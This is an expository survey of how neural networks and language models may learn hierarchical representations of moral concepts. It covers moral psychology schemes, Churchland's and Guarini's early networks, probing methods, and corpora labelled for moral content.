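# Learning hierarchical representations of moral judgements from text

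## What a hierarchy of moral concepts is, and how a network could hold one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets using examples. Researchers have trained such networks on texts that people had labelled as right or wrong, or as expressing a value such as care or loyalty. They have also examined which moral concepts language models learn from ordinary text. Much of this work concerns hierarchy. "Unfair" is a narrower concept than "wrong", and both apply only to moral matters. A hierarchical representation groups specific concepts under broader ones, or builds broader ones from them.

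Reading values out of text at scale has practical uses. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, list monitoring political messages, studying public opinion and checking AI-written text for bias towards particular values. Moral structure inside a language model is also of theoretical interest, because the model has learned from words alone, without a body or a social life. Any such structure therefore bears on whether moral structure can arise from language, as Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*.

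### One text, several judgements

The sentence "Dana told the manager that her closest friend at work had been taking money from the till" describes two acts, and a reader can judge each at several levels.

| Question | The friend takes the money | Dana reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a moral matter? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it right or wrong? | Wrong | Readers will disagree |
| Which broad group of concerns? | Protecting individuals | Holding groups together |
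| Which specific value? | Fairness | Loyalty, perhaps authority |

If Dana had told the manager that the till was out of paper, the first answer would be "no" and the other questions would not apply. The actual sentence falls into two branches of the scheme at once, which is common in real text and causes much of the difficulty in labelling it later.

The verdict of right or wrong doesn't fit neatly into this hierarchy. A judgement about loyalty can be positive or negative, and so can one about fairness, so the verdict is more like a plus or minus sign attached to every level. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) treats it this way, with a supporting and an opposing version of each category in its tree.

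### The categories people have proposed

The table's last two rows come from Moral Foundations Theory, which most of the machine-learning work uses. The theory holds that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns. Graham (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, explains these concerns by arguing that evolution prepared the human mind to learn some values more easily than others, because our ancestors repeatedly faced certain social problems. Graham calls this preparation a "first draft" that each culture revises.

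| Foundation | Group | Ancestral problem | Present-day triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Individualizing | Protecting children | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters |
| Fairness | Individualizing | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines |
| Loyalty | Binding | Forming cohesive coalitions | Sports teams, nations |
| Authority | Binding | Getting on within hierarchies | Bosses, respected professionals |
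| Sanctity | Binding | Avoiding infectious disease | Immigration, unconventional sexuality |

Graham does not regard the list as final. Later versions add liberty, usually on the individualizing side, and some split fairness into equality and proportionality.

The theory is a hierarchy because it sorts its foundations into two groups. Individualizing foundations concern the treatment of persons, and binding foundations concern the treatment of communities. *The Moral Foundations of Desired Cultural Tightness* calls these groups "superordinate categories", while *Moral Foundations Predict Religious Orientations in New Zealand* criticizes the theory for applying the word "foundations" to both levels. Graham derives the five foundations partly from the anthropologist Richard Shweder, who distinguished an ethic of autonomy (care and fairness), an ethic of community (loyalty and authority) and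 an ethic of divinity (sanctity). The binding group therefore combines Shweder's ethics of community and divinity. A network that grouped sanctity separately from loyalty and authority would match Shweder's division rather than the two-group version. Researchers disagree about how well questionnaire answers support any of these structures, and *Remapping the foundations of morality* found that existing models of the theory's main questionnaire fit poorly.

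Schwartz values are a wider set because they cover everything people treat as a guiding principle in life, including pleasure and success. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines nineteen of them. Conformity–rules ("compliance with rules, laws, and formal obligations") and benevolence–dependability ("being a reliable and trustworthy member of the ingroup") both fit Dana's situation well. The values form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

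Researchers form broader categories by dividing the circle into arcs. The best-known division has four, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. Others separate growth from self-protection, or a personal focus from a social one. The personal–social division groups Dana's two values together, but the four-way division puts conformity–rules in conservation and benevolence–dependability in self-transcendence. Schwartz accepted from the start that the boundaries were loose, and in 1992 called the partition of the circle "arbitrary"; later work compared the values to the continuous circle of colours. A researcher may use all nineteen values, an older set of ten, the four arcs or just two halves. The values therefore have a correct order around the circle, but no single correct tree for a network to learn.

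Some psychologists doubt that there are several separate moral concerns. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) argue that moral judgement rests on perceived harm, meaning an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient. Their opening example is a man who "intentionally gished the little girl, who cried". Readers condemn the act even though "gish" is not a word, because they recognise the pattern of agent, damage and victim. Broken norms and negative feeling also matter in this theory, but harm separates the immoral from the merely odd or disgusting. Because the harm need only be perceived, people can disagree about what is immoral, and their views can change. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* gives the example of smoking, which was seen as a personal choice until people learned that second-hand smoke hurts children. In Dana's case,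 someone who sees the employer as the victim will blame the friend, and someone who sees the friend as the victim will blame Dana. Schein and Gray keep the foundations as useful names for varieties of value, like genres of music, but deny that each has its own mental mechanism. Their hierarchy has a single dimension, harm, at the top and an open-ended variety of values beneath it.

Philosophers sort moral thinking differently, by the kind of reason that makes an act right. In consequentialism the reason is the outcome, so Dana acted rightly if reporting leaves people better off overall than silence would have. In deontology it is duties and rights, which may bind even when breaking them would do more good. Dana may owe her employer honesty, and may also have promised her friend secrecy. In virtue ethics it is character, so the right act is what an honest and loyal person would do in her place.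 These three families of normative theory are a separate classification from the psychological schemes, because supporters of all three can condemn the theft as unfair while giving different grounds. Both "fairness" and "deontology" can therefore apply to the same sentence, and a tree that treated them as alternatives would be confused.

### How a network turns a text into numbers

A network computes only with numbers, so it starts by replacing each word, or piece of a word, with an embedding: a list of numbers arranged so that similar words or texts lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. Suppose for illustration that two were enough, and that "stealing" had the embedding (3, 4), "cheating" (4, 3) and "lunch" (4, −3). The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists and ignores their lengths:

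$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths, which are 5 for all three words. "Stealing" and "cheating" score (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and "stealing" and "lunch" score (12 − 12)/25 = 0. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite directions. A small positive score is stronger evidence of a relation in a real model than in this two-dimensional example. Two random lists of 2,048 numbers typically have a cosine about 0.02 away from 0, so even 0.25 is a sign that two words have something in common.

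The embeddings then pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights and adds up the results, then usually applies a simple rule, such as turning negative totals into zero. Given the input (3, 4), a unit with weights 0.5 and 1 produces 5.5, and a unit with weights 1 and −1 produces −1, which becomes 0. The layer's output, (5.5, 0), is an activation. Like an embedding, it can be treated as a point in a space, and it becomes the next layer's input. The main language model in Reblitz-Richardson (2026), *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, is small by current standards, with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per activation.

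Nearly all recent work uses a design called the transformer. Its distinctive step is attention, which adds to each word's list a weighted mixture of the lists for other words. The network computes new weights for every text. In Dana's sentence, "taking" might start at (1, 0) and draw three quarters of its mixture from "friend", at (0, 4), and one quarter from "manager", at (4, 0). The mixture is (1, 3), and adding it to the original gives (2, 3). (A real transformer also changes the lists before mixing them.) After this step, the numbers for "taking" carry information about who did the taking. Large language models are mostly transformers trained to predict the next word, and each word in them can draw only on the words before it.

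A transformer produces an activation for every word, so researchers have to choose how to represent a whole text as one point. Reblitz-Richardson averages the activations of all the words. Yu and colleagues use the last word's activation, which is the only one that can draw on the whole text.

The network gives sensible answers only after training has adjusted its weights. In supervised training, people supply texts with the correct labels, and the procedure changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error. If the network gives Dana's sentence a probability of 0.3 of being moral, and the correct label is "moral", the standard penalty is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. Raising the probability to 0.6 cuts the penalty to about 0.51. The procedure repeats these adjustments over thousands of examples. Yeste and Rosso train on 44,758 sentences. They use another 14,904 to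 choose settings, such as how high a probability must be to count as a "yes", and hold back 14,569 for the final test because a network may memorise the sentences it trained on.

A language model needs no moral labels for training, because the next word in the text serves as the correct answer. Researchers can examine what it has learned about morality by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. The probe's weights give a concept direction, a line in activation space along which texts with a concept differ from texts without it. Subtracting the average activations of the two groups also gives a concept direction. If texts about loyalty average (5, 6) and other texts average (2, 2), the difference is (3, 4), and texts further along that line count as more related to loyalty. Researchers can then use cosine similarity to compare two concepts, just as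 they use it to compare two words.

Classifiers of moral concepts are hard to score because moral labels are rare, and some are much rarer than others. In Yeste and Rosso's test sentences, societal security appears in 7.9 per cent and humility in 0.21 per cent. In a test of 100 sentences, 50 might express fairness and 4 humility. A classifier marks 50 sentences as fairness and gets 40 right. Its precision (the share of its "yes" answers that are correct) and its recall (the share of true cases it finds) are both 0.8. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is also 0.8. For humility, the classifier marks two sentences and gets one right, so precision is 0.5, recall is 0.25 and F1 is about 0.33. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, here about 0.57. Ordinary accuracy would hide the poor result for humility, because the classifier is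 right about humility in 96 of the 100 sentences, the same number as a classifier that never predicts it.

### Four things called hierarchical

Papers in this field use "hierarchical" to describe at least four things: label taxonomies, the way smaller units of text combine into larger ones, the sequence of layers in a network, and nested clusters.

A label taxonomy is a tree of categories that people fix in advance and that annotators and classifiers choose from. Yeste and Rosso's has nineteen Schwartz values under eight broader categories, and a category counts as present in a sentence whenever at least one of its values is present. They call a classifier's output hierarchy-consistent if every value it predicts comes with the categories above it. Their taxonomy is not strictly a tree, because the eight categories come from dividing the same circle of values in several different ways. Every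 value therefore has at least three parents, and humility has five.

Words form sentences, and sentences form documents. Some networks follow this structure by encoding each sentence and then combining the results into an encoding of the document. This helps with moral judgement because the network can use the context around a sentence. For example, "She told the manager" means little unless the previous sentence mentions money missing from the till. But the levels of this hierarchy are increasingly large pieces of text, not increasingly broad moral concepts.

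A network's layers compute in sequence, but that order alone doesn't guarantee that later layers represent more abstract concepts. In image networks, early layers tend to respond to edges and later ones to whole objects. This encouraged the hope that the layers of a language network would likewise progress from words to abstract moral concepts, but whether they do has to be measured.

Clusters of texts can nest inside larger clusters in a network's learned space. Texts about fairness might lie close together and near those about care, with the two clusters forming a larger one far from loyalty and authority. A standard way to look for this nesting is to repeatedly merge the two closest points or groups until one group remains. The record of the merges is a tree, whose branches nobody has to specify in advance. A network can also be trained to reflect a given hierarchy. Kim and colleagues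 do this with a penalty that pulls texts together according to how much of their path through a label taxonomy they share, arguing that current models often neglect this structure.

A network's outputs can follow a hierarchy of moral labels without its representations being arranged hierarchically, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a network's directions for care, fairness, loyalty and authority are all at right angles, so every cosine between them is zero. Four probes could detect the four foundations perfectly, and a one-line rule could then add "individualizing" or "binding" to each answer. The output would follow the label taxonomy without error, but no pair of concepts would be closer than any other, so the space would contain no nested clusters.

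Layers do not supply them either. Reblitz-Richardson ran a clustering procedure on six foundation directions at each of the model's 16 layers and did not find the individualizing–binding division at any of them. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which are on opposite sides of that division. This is weak evidence against the division, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect result could not have reached the usual threshold of statistical significance. But it does show that a deep network need not display the expected tree. The layers also need not represent moral concepts in order from broad to specific. In earlier work, Reblitz-Richardson could already read moral content from the model's first layer.

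Clusters may have nothing to do with morality. A representation space could place sentences about shops in one region and sentences about families in another, with subdivisions inside each, and a clustering procedure would return a tree of topics. Similarly, a network that reads documents sentence by sentence may do a task unrelated to morality, such as filtering spam.

### Readable, and matching what?

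Even if a network contains a hierarchy in one of these senses, the hierarchy may not be interpretable, and it may not match the categories of psychology and philosophy. It is interpretable if a person can examine a cluster, a concept direction or some smaller internal feature, name the concept, and use the name to predict which new texts will fall under it.

The answers can differ. A person could perhaps make sense of a cluster that joins care with sanctity, as a concern for vulnerable bodies, though Moral Foundations Theory has no such group. A cluster might also coincide almost exactly with the binding foundations only because the training texts for those foundations often mentioned armies and churches. Anyone who called that cluster "binding" would make bad predictions about a text on loyalty between friends, such as Dana's.

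Matching also depends on the scheme, since each predicts a different shape. Under Moral Foundations Theory, care should lie closer to fairness than to authority. Schwartz's theory predicts a ring, with compatible values side by side. Schein and Gray's account predicts a strong shared axis of perceived harm, but it allows for many varieties of value, so separate directions for separate foundations would not refute it. The normative theories predict that texts will group by type of reason, whatever their subject. Two arguments from outcomes, one about theft and one about medicine, would lie closer together than two arguments about theft that appeal to different principles.

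## Early neural networks that sorted moral cases

Philosophers were discussing nested moral concepts in neural networks long before anyone could look for them in a language model. Paul Churchland, a philosopher of mind, developed the best-known account in the 1990s as a theory of the human brain. He treated moral knowledge as a skill, like playing chess, while most Western moral philosophy had treated it as knowledge of rules. In his theory, the brain stores this skill in the strengths of the connections between its neurons.

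### Churchland's moral space

The proposal treats the activations of a single layer of neurons as a point in space, with each input producing its own point. Before training, these points are in no useful order. Training changes the connections between neurons until inputs of the same kind produce nearby points. The centre of each group is a prototype, roughly the average of the examples, which need not match any one of them. The network classifies a new input by its nearest prototype.

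Suppose there were only two neurons, with the prototype for stealing at (2, 8) and the one for lying at (8, 2). Padding an expenses claim resembles both. If it produces the point (4, 7), it is √5 (about 2.2) away from stealing and √41 (about 6.4) away from lying, so the network would class it as stealing.

In 1998 Churchland drew a moral space of this sort. The drawing has three axes, each showing the activity of one neuron, though a real space would have many more. The axes have no moral meaning of their own. The main boundary separates morally significant actions from all others. Among the significant actions, bad ones lie apart from praiseworthy ones, and the bad region contains smaller regions for lying, cheating, betraying, stealing, tormenting and murdering. Similar vices lie close together, and so do similar virtues.

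Churchland's tree separates morally good actions from bad ones before dividing them into more specific concepts. A major boundary would therefore separate betraying a friend from standing by one, whereas Moral Foundations Theory groups both under loyalty.

The drawing was an illustration and did not come from a trained moral network. Churchland modelled it on a network that had learned to tell faces from other things, male faces from female ones, and a few named people from each other. That network's activations fell into nested regions, but it had been trained on all three distinctions, and therefore on every level of the hierarchy. Training a moral network only to separate bad acts from praiseworthy ones would not require it to form separate regions for lying and cheating.

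Churchland used this picture to explain moral ambiguity, argument and changes in moral thinking. A situation is ambiguous when its point lies near two prototypes, as when someone wonders whether to tell a friend about a hurtful remark or spare the friend's feelings. People arguing about abortion try to change where the other person places the fetus, moving it closer to "a clutch of cells" or to "a miniature person". The hierarchy can also change. When Hobbes presented scattered obligations as parts of a single social contract, the idea of a contract, borrowed from elsewhere, became a broader category that included the old prototypes.

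The case against rules rests on more ordinary observations. Churchland, in *Rules* (2015), notes that an adult chimpanzee will return stolen food to an infant, though chimpanzees have no language to state a rule in. A relative of Churchland's whose stroke had destroyed her capacity for language still shared out pastries fairly among the children. A schoolchild who sees a classmate take a banana from someone else's lunch bag recognises theft within a second, though the child may be wrong, since the banana could have been the classmate's. These examples make it plausible that much moral recognition does not depend on consulting stated rules. They are weaker evidence for a nested space, because an unstructured collection of prototypes would explain them equally well.

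### Clark's objection

Andy Clark, another philosopher who favoured neural-network accounts of the mind, thought that Churchland had left out language. He makes two arguments for this in his essay *Word and Action*, published in *Moral Epistemology Naturalized* (2000), edited by Campbell and Hunter.

Clark argued that people do much of their moral thinking together. When they disagree about euthanasia, for example, they need a policy that groups with different needs can accept. They put their concerns into short statements and exchange these until they reach a tolerable compromise. Churchland had described stateable rules as a "pale and partial reflection" of a person's moral character. Clark replied that even crude summaries are indispensable to this joint work, however much individual know-how they leave out.

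Clark also argued that learning procedures with no prior knowledge of a subject tend to find only its shallow regularities. Two poker hands, 9-10-J-Q-K and 10-J-Q-K-A, share a relation that is hard to find by comparing them card by card. Once someone labels both "straight", the common feature is obvious. Clark suggested that words such as "promise", "duty" and "right" do the same for patterns in social life that people might otherwise never notice.

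If Clark is right, a network could learn the upper levels of a moral hierarchy from the vocabulary people supply rather than from individual cases. People may supply this vocabulary directly, when annotators attach labels, or indirectly, through the moral words in a language model's training text.

Churchland accepted most of this. The reply, *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition* (2000), calls Clark's essay "a step forward from which there should be no retreat". It agrees that moral cognition combines the brain's non-verbal mechanisms with a social "scaffolding" made largely of language, and that this scaffolding improves on what the brain could do alone. Clark (2000), in *Making Moral Space*, still saw a disagreement over the role of moral talk and over what morality and moral progress are. Churchland's later example of the stroke patient does little to settle it, because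 Clark's second argument is about learning, and the patient had learned her moral skills over decades with her language intact.

### Guarini's network

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, trained neural networks on moral cases. *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013) describes his Moral Case Classifier, a network of only 57 units. Its cases are built from a small set of phrases.

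| Part of the case | Choices |
|---|---|
| People | Jack, Jill |
| Action | Killing, allowing to die |
| Motive | Six, such as self-defence and revenge |
| Consequence | Eight, such as freedom from an imposed burden, or many innocents suffering |

Each phrase had its own fixed list of numbers, which went into eight input units. The network received a case one phrase at a time: first "Jill", then "kills", and so on. Because the verdict depends on the whole case, the network needed some memory of the earlier phrases. Guarini used a simple recurrent network, which copies the values of its 24 hidden units into 24 "context" units after each phrase and feeds them back in with the next one. In simplified form,

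$$h_t=f(Wx_t+Uh_{t-1}),\qquad y_t=g(v\cdot h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current phrase, $h_{t-1}$ is the stored copy, and $h_t$ is the new hidden activation. Training adjusts the weights $W$, $U$ and $v$. The functions $f$ and $g$ are the units' fixed response rules. The single output $y_t$ should be 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one.

Guarini trained the network in two ways: either its target output was zero until the case was complete, or it classified the case as each phrase came in. Phrase-by-phrase training always took less time and sometimes succeeded where the other method failed altogether. All the 2013 results come from phrase-by-phrase training, with 59 training cases and 267 test cases.

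Some of the cases follow a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, you wake to find that kidnappers have connected your kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Thomson compared this to pregnancy after rape, since in both cases force has made one life depend on another. Guarini trained the network to give "permissible" for allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden, and "impermissible" for killing someone to escape one. Guarini chose these labels as an example and was not taking a position on abortion.

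Each of these two combinations appeared in 4 training cases and 33 test cases. The network gave all 66 test cases, about a quarter of the test set, the verdict taught for their combination. Guarini gives no error rate for the other 201 cases and does not list any that the network got wrong, so it is hard to tell how well it generalised overall. The case that receives most attention involves a mismatch inside the network that became visible only when Guarini examined the hidden layer.

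### Inside the hidden layer

Each completed case produces a pattern of activation across the 24 hidden units, so the 326 cases can be treated as points in 24 dimensions. Guarini used principal component analysis, which rotates the axes so that the first runs along the direction in which the points vary most, the second along the next most variable direction, and so on. To show 14 of these dimensions at once, Guarini drew each case as a cone whose position, width, height, tilt and colours represented its values on those dimensions.

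Permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the first component. Some separation was unavoidable in any working network, because the output unit takes a single weighted sum of the hidden values and can separate the two verdicts only by a flat boundary.

The arrangement within each side is more interesting, because nobody had supplied labels for it. Cases with more features such as killing, revenge and suffering innocents generally lay further towards the impermissible end. Self-defence, relief of extreme suffering and freedom from a burden moved cases the other way. Among the permissible cases, those that involved freedom from a burden or saving many innocent lives scored high on the fifth component, and those that involved both scored higher still. The cases therefore had finer structure within each verdict, as in Churchland's drawing, but the differences were a matter of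 degree, and the groups overlapped where Churchland had drawn separate regions.

The mismatch concerned killing to escape an imposed burden. The network's output for this case was "impermissible", yet its hidden activation lay closer to the permissible cases. "Closer" here means Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely a cluster spreads:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}S^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

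The vector $\mu$ is the cluster's centre and the matrix $S$ describes its spread in each direction. Suppose a case lies 4 units from the centres of both clusters, and the typical spread in that direction is 4 units for permissible cases and 1 for impermissible ones. Its distance is then 1 from the permissible cluster and 4 from the impermissible one. The result for the burden case could therefore be partly due to permissible cases being more scattered. Guarini is open to replacing the measure, and knew of no experiments on which measure best fits human judgements of moral similarity.

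### Reasons that push in one direction

Guarini wanted to use this space in a dispute between moral generalists and particularists. Both sides accept that people can perceive an act as wrong, as Tsu (2020) explains in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, but only generalists think rules are essential to doing so. The best-known particularist, Jonathan Dancy, denies that there are general moral principles and that acting morally consists in applying them, according to *A particularistic moral mind* (Marrone, 2021), which goes on to criticise his view. Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without moral rules.

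The rule "killing is wrong" can be read as a total or a contributory standard. If it is a total standard, every killing is wrong, whatever else is true of it. If it is a contributory standard, killing always counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. Such a consideration is called a contributory, or *pro tanto*, reason. In self-defence, for example, the killing still counts against the act, while saving one's own life counts in its favour.

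Guarini uses a weak form of the idea, in which a reason's strength can vary but its direction stays the same. Detailed planning might make a killing during a bank robbery worse, but in a just war of self-defence it might make killing less bad by keeping it under control. Some reasons also count only under certain conditions. For example, a promise gives no reason to act if keeping it has become impossible.

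On this reading, killing pushes the network towards "impermissible" and freedom from a burden pushes it towards "permissible". Guarini tested the two separately. The network classified "Jack kills Jill", with nothing added, as impermissible. To test freedom from a burden, Guarini replaced the action with a list of numbers the network had never seen, as if the sentence read "Jill *blank* Jack and freedom from imposed burden results". The network classified this as permissible.

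Guarini's explanation of the mismatch is that both reasons keep their directions throughout the network but change in strength between the hidden layer and the output. Some invented numbers show how this would work:

| | Killing | Freedom from a burden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer | −2 | +3 | +1, closer to permissible |
| Output | −3 | +2 | −1, impermissible |

The rival reading is a strong form of holism, in which killing to escape a burden works as an indivisible whole whose parts contribute nothing separately. Guarini objects that this does not explain the layout of the space, where adding killing to a case reliably moves it one way and adding freedom from a burden moves it the other. It would also leave learning unexplained, because if killing had no regular effect across cases, training on 59 cases could not help the network classify 267 new ones.

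I find that persuasive against strong holism, but Dancy's own view is more moderate.

This version gives each reason a default direction, which the context can cancel or reverse, and a network could generalise from defaults too. Guarini's reply relies on human judgement. In one example, a large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and everyone inside will die unless he is moved. In one case the others must kill him, in another they must wound him gravely, and in a third they need only ask him to push a little harder. Even someone who thinks all three acts are permissible will probably find the killing more like the wounding than like the request. That makes sense if killing still counts against the act after being outweighed, but is harder to explain if the context has reduced its weight to zero.

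The remaining difference is whether people can list the conditions under which a reason keeps its direction. Guarini calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short enough for people to reason with. In the earlier *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini imagines a principle that fills 1,000 encyclopaedia volumes, too long for anyone to use. The network cannot settle this question because any list of exceptions would be fairly short with only 18 phrases. Guarini acknowledges that more complex systems may behave differently.

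### Could the coding have produced the clusters?

Every case involving killing contained the same list of numbers for "kills", so even an untrained network would tend to give these cases similar activations. Recurrent networks also tend to depend heavily on the most recent phrases, and in Guarini's example the consequence comes last. Clusters of cases with the same consequence are therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about morality.

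Accidental resemblances between phrases are another problem. Guarini had 18 phrases, but at most eight lists of eight numbers can all be at right angles to each other, so some phrases must have started out more alike than others, regardless of their meaning. The numbers for the blank phrase might also happen to resemble those for "allows to die".

The coding explains the order along the first component less convincingly. Cases of self-defence and relief of suffering lay in one direction, and cases of revenge and suffering innocents lay in the other. Unless the lists of numbers happened to follow the same division, the network must have learned this order from the verdicts in its training. Most likely, the coding helped to form the groups and the verdicts determined where they lay.

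Guarini checked whether an imbalance in the examples could explain the burden case. It probably could not, given the equal counts of 4 and 33, but this check does not address the coding. Better tests, which Guarini does not report, would be to repeat the analysis on an untrained network or to retrain the network after shuffling which numbers stand for which phrase. If killing and revenge still lay on the same side after several shuffles, the coding could not be responsible.

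The training method complicates the separate tests of killing and freedom. Guarini says that the network never trained directly on "Jack kills Jill" as a case. But phrase-by-phrase training requires the network to classify a case before it is complete, so it may have learned a verdict for those words as the opening of longer cases. Also, if Guarini arrived at the verdicts by weighing considerations against each other, a network that fitted them would show signs of weighing. The contributory structure could therefore be real but reflect the labels more than moral reasons in general.

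### From phrases to sentences

Sorting cases described in ordinary text is much harder. Guarini's network was given the morally relevant features, whereas a reader of the sentence about Dana has to work out that taking money from the till is theft. The sentence also places one act inside another, because Dana reports what her friend did, and Guarini's cases did not include such relations between relations. Unlike modern embeddings, the network's fixed lists of numbers also contained no information about how people use the words.

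The network also had no labels for care, loyalty or any other specific value. It was trained only to distinguish permissible from impermissible cases. Its finer groupings followed phrases already in the input, so they could not show whether a network would discover a moral concept that its input never mentions.

Guarini discusses an example of this difficulty. "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" have no phrase in common, but someone who understands autonomy can see that both acts violate it. The network would need another system to detect the violation, and then further training on cases that mention autonomy. People who learn a new concept often see old cases differently almost at once, and Guarini doubts that they do this by retraining on the whole set of cases.

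## How texts are labelled for moral content at several levels

Guarini's network was trained with only two labels, so any finer grouping had to come from the cases. Most later networks learn from texts that people have labelled at several levels, and much of the hierarchy in their output comes from the annotation scheme. If annotators choose "loyalty" only after deciding that a text is moral, a classifier trained on their labels will tend to assign "loyalty" only to texts it also labels as moral. The scheme also determines which texts count as moral.

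### One sentence, five schemes

Annotators could be asked several different things about Dana's sentence. For the ETHICS dataset, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, had people judge whether a narrator clearly should not have acted as they did. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, had people write down the everyday rules that a situation brought to mind and then label those rules. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, label the moral concern that an author is voicing. In the ValueEval'24 competition, described in Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), the labels are the Schwartz values that a sentence refers to. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, look for passages that use a moral value to support a demand.

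No annotator has seen Dana's sentence, but the guidelines suggest these labels:

| Scheme | Likely labels |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (with Dana as narrator) | Not clearly wrong, or discarded because people disagree |
| Social Chemistry 101 | "It's wrong to steal from your employer": fairness. "It's bad to inform on a friend": loyalty |
| Reddit corpus | Non-moral |
| ValueEval'24 | Conformity–rules, benevolence–dependability |
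| Moralization Corpus | Not a moralization |

The Reddit label may be surprising, because the sentence reports two acts that most readers would judge. But its author expresses no attitude toward either. If the author had written "Dana betrayed her closest friend by telling the manager", the label would be loyalty, even though Dana's action would be the same. Adding "and she should apologise" would probably make it a moralization as well, because the text would then contain a demand.

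### Whether an act is right and which value a text expresses

ETHICS labels mostly concern acts and claims about them, while the Reddit, ValueEval'24 and Moralization labels concern what a text expresses or refers to. For example, annotators can label a speech praising loyalty to a criminal gang as expressing loyalty, even if they disapprove of the gang.

The positive or negative label attached to a value also means different things in different schemes, so a classifier trained on one scheme's labels has not learned the others'. In ETHICS, a negative label means that someone should not have done the act. In Trager and colleagues' guide, "vice" means that the text conveys that something bad should not happen, so a tweet condemning cruelty is labelled as vice under care even though its author is defending care. In ValueEval'24, "constrained" means that whatever the sentence describes hinders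 the value.

Researchers often blur the distinction between detecting the moral concerns expressed in a text and reasoning about them. A classifier can detect an appeal to authority without reasoning about whether the authority deserves obedience. Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025) train classifiers on tweets and comments labelled for expressed concerns in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, yet they call the systems they want to evaluate "moral reasoning models".

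ETHICS has a similar problem with its names for ethical theories. Workers wrote separate material for each of five perspectives: justice, virtue ethics, deontology, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. They did not read texts and decide which theory each one reflected. Many justice items have the form "X deserves Y because of Z", while one kind of deontology item gives a job and a supposed duty, such as a teacher who should give feedback to students. A network could learn to separate the theories by these sentence patterns alone. For the utilitarian items, workers ranked pairs of events by how pleasant they would be for the person involved, not by what is right, so eating a sour apple ranks above eating a laundry pod.

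Forbes and colleagues list four rules for the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me": injuring people is unacceptable, people should not steal, betraying a friend is bad, and wanting revenge is OK. Each rule gets its own labels, so annotators can assign several moral foundations to one situation without having to choose between them. They record the judgement the rule makes, even if they reject it, and separately estimate how many people would agree with the rule.

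*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) applies the same method to chatbot replies. When asked about illegal marijuana, one chatbot replied that it smoked to relax. One of the annotators' rules for this reply was "Breaking the law is wrong", which is based on authority and which the reply violates. Another was "It's okay to try recreational drugs", which is based on liberty and fits the reply. Annotators label the moral foundation of each rule and, separately, whether the reply agrees with the rule.

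### The corpora and their levels

The oldest large corpus of texts labelled for the moral foundations they express is the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus of 2020. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) describes and reuses it.

| Corpus | Material | Levels of label | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Over 130,000 examples, mostly written for the dataset, some from Reddit | Five perspectives, with a verdict or ranking in each | English-speaking crowd workers; Reddit voters for longer cases |
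| Social Chemistry 101 | 104,000 situations from Reddit, an advice column and short stories; 292,000 rules | Type of rule, five foundations, good or bad, and others | Crowd workers |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | 38,000 questions with chatbot replies; 99,000 rules | Reply's agreement with the rule, severity, six foundations | 186 US crowd workers |
| Twitter corpus | 35,108 tweets on seven topics | Non-moral, or five foundations split into virtue and vice | 23 trained annotators |
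| Reddit corpus | 16,123 comments from 12 forums | Non-moral, thin morality or six foundations | Five main annotators, chosen from 27 trained students |
| ValueEval'24 | About 3,000 texts of 400 to 800 words | Nineteen values, each attained or constrained | Annotators for the ValuesML project |
| Moralization Corpus | 11,503 German passages in seven genres | Moralization or not, then its parts | Two for the first decision, six for the parts |

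The Reddit corpus has the most explicit hierarchy. Annotators first look for any of six foundations, which include equality and proportionality because Trager and colleagues split fairness in two. If they find none, they look for "thin morality", a moral judgement with no clear foundation, such as "John is a good man". They mark the comment as non-moral only if that is missing too. Thin-morality comments are therefore labelled only at the broad level, as moral. Thin morality is the most common moral label in the corpus, with 2,414 comments, compared with 2,032 for care and 323 for purity.

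Later users of the corpus often remove this level. Naranbat and colleagues exclude comments with labels that the Twitter corpus doesn't use. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) keeps the thin comments but counts them as negative examples for every foundation. In that training data, "What he did was absolutely wrong" has the same labels as "I have no idea what to say". This is reasonable for detecting specific foundations, but anyone who reads "no foundation" as "not moral" will miss the most general moral language.

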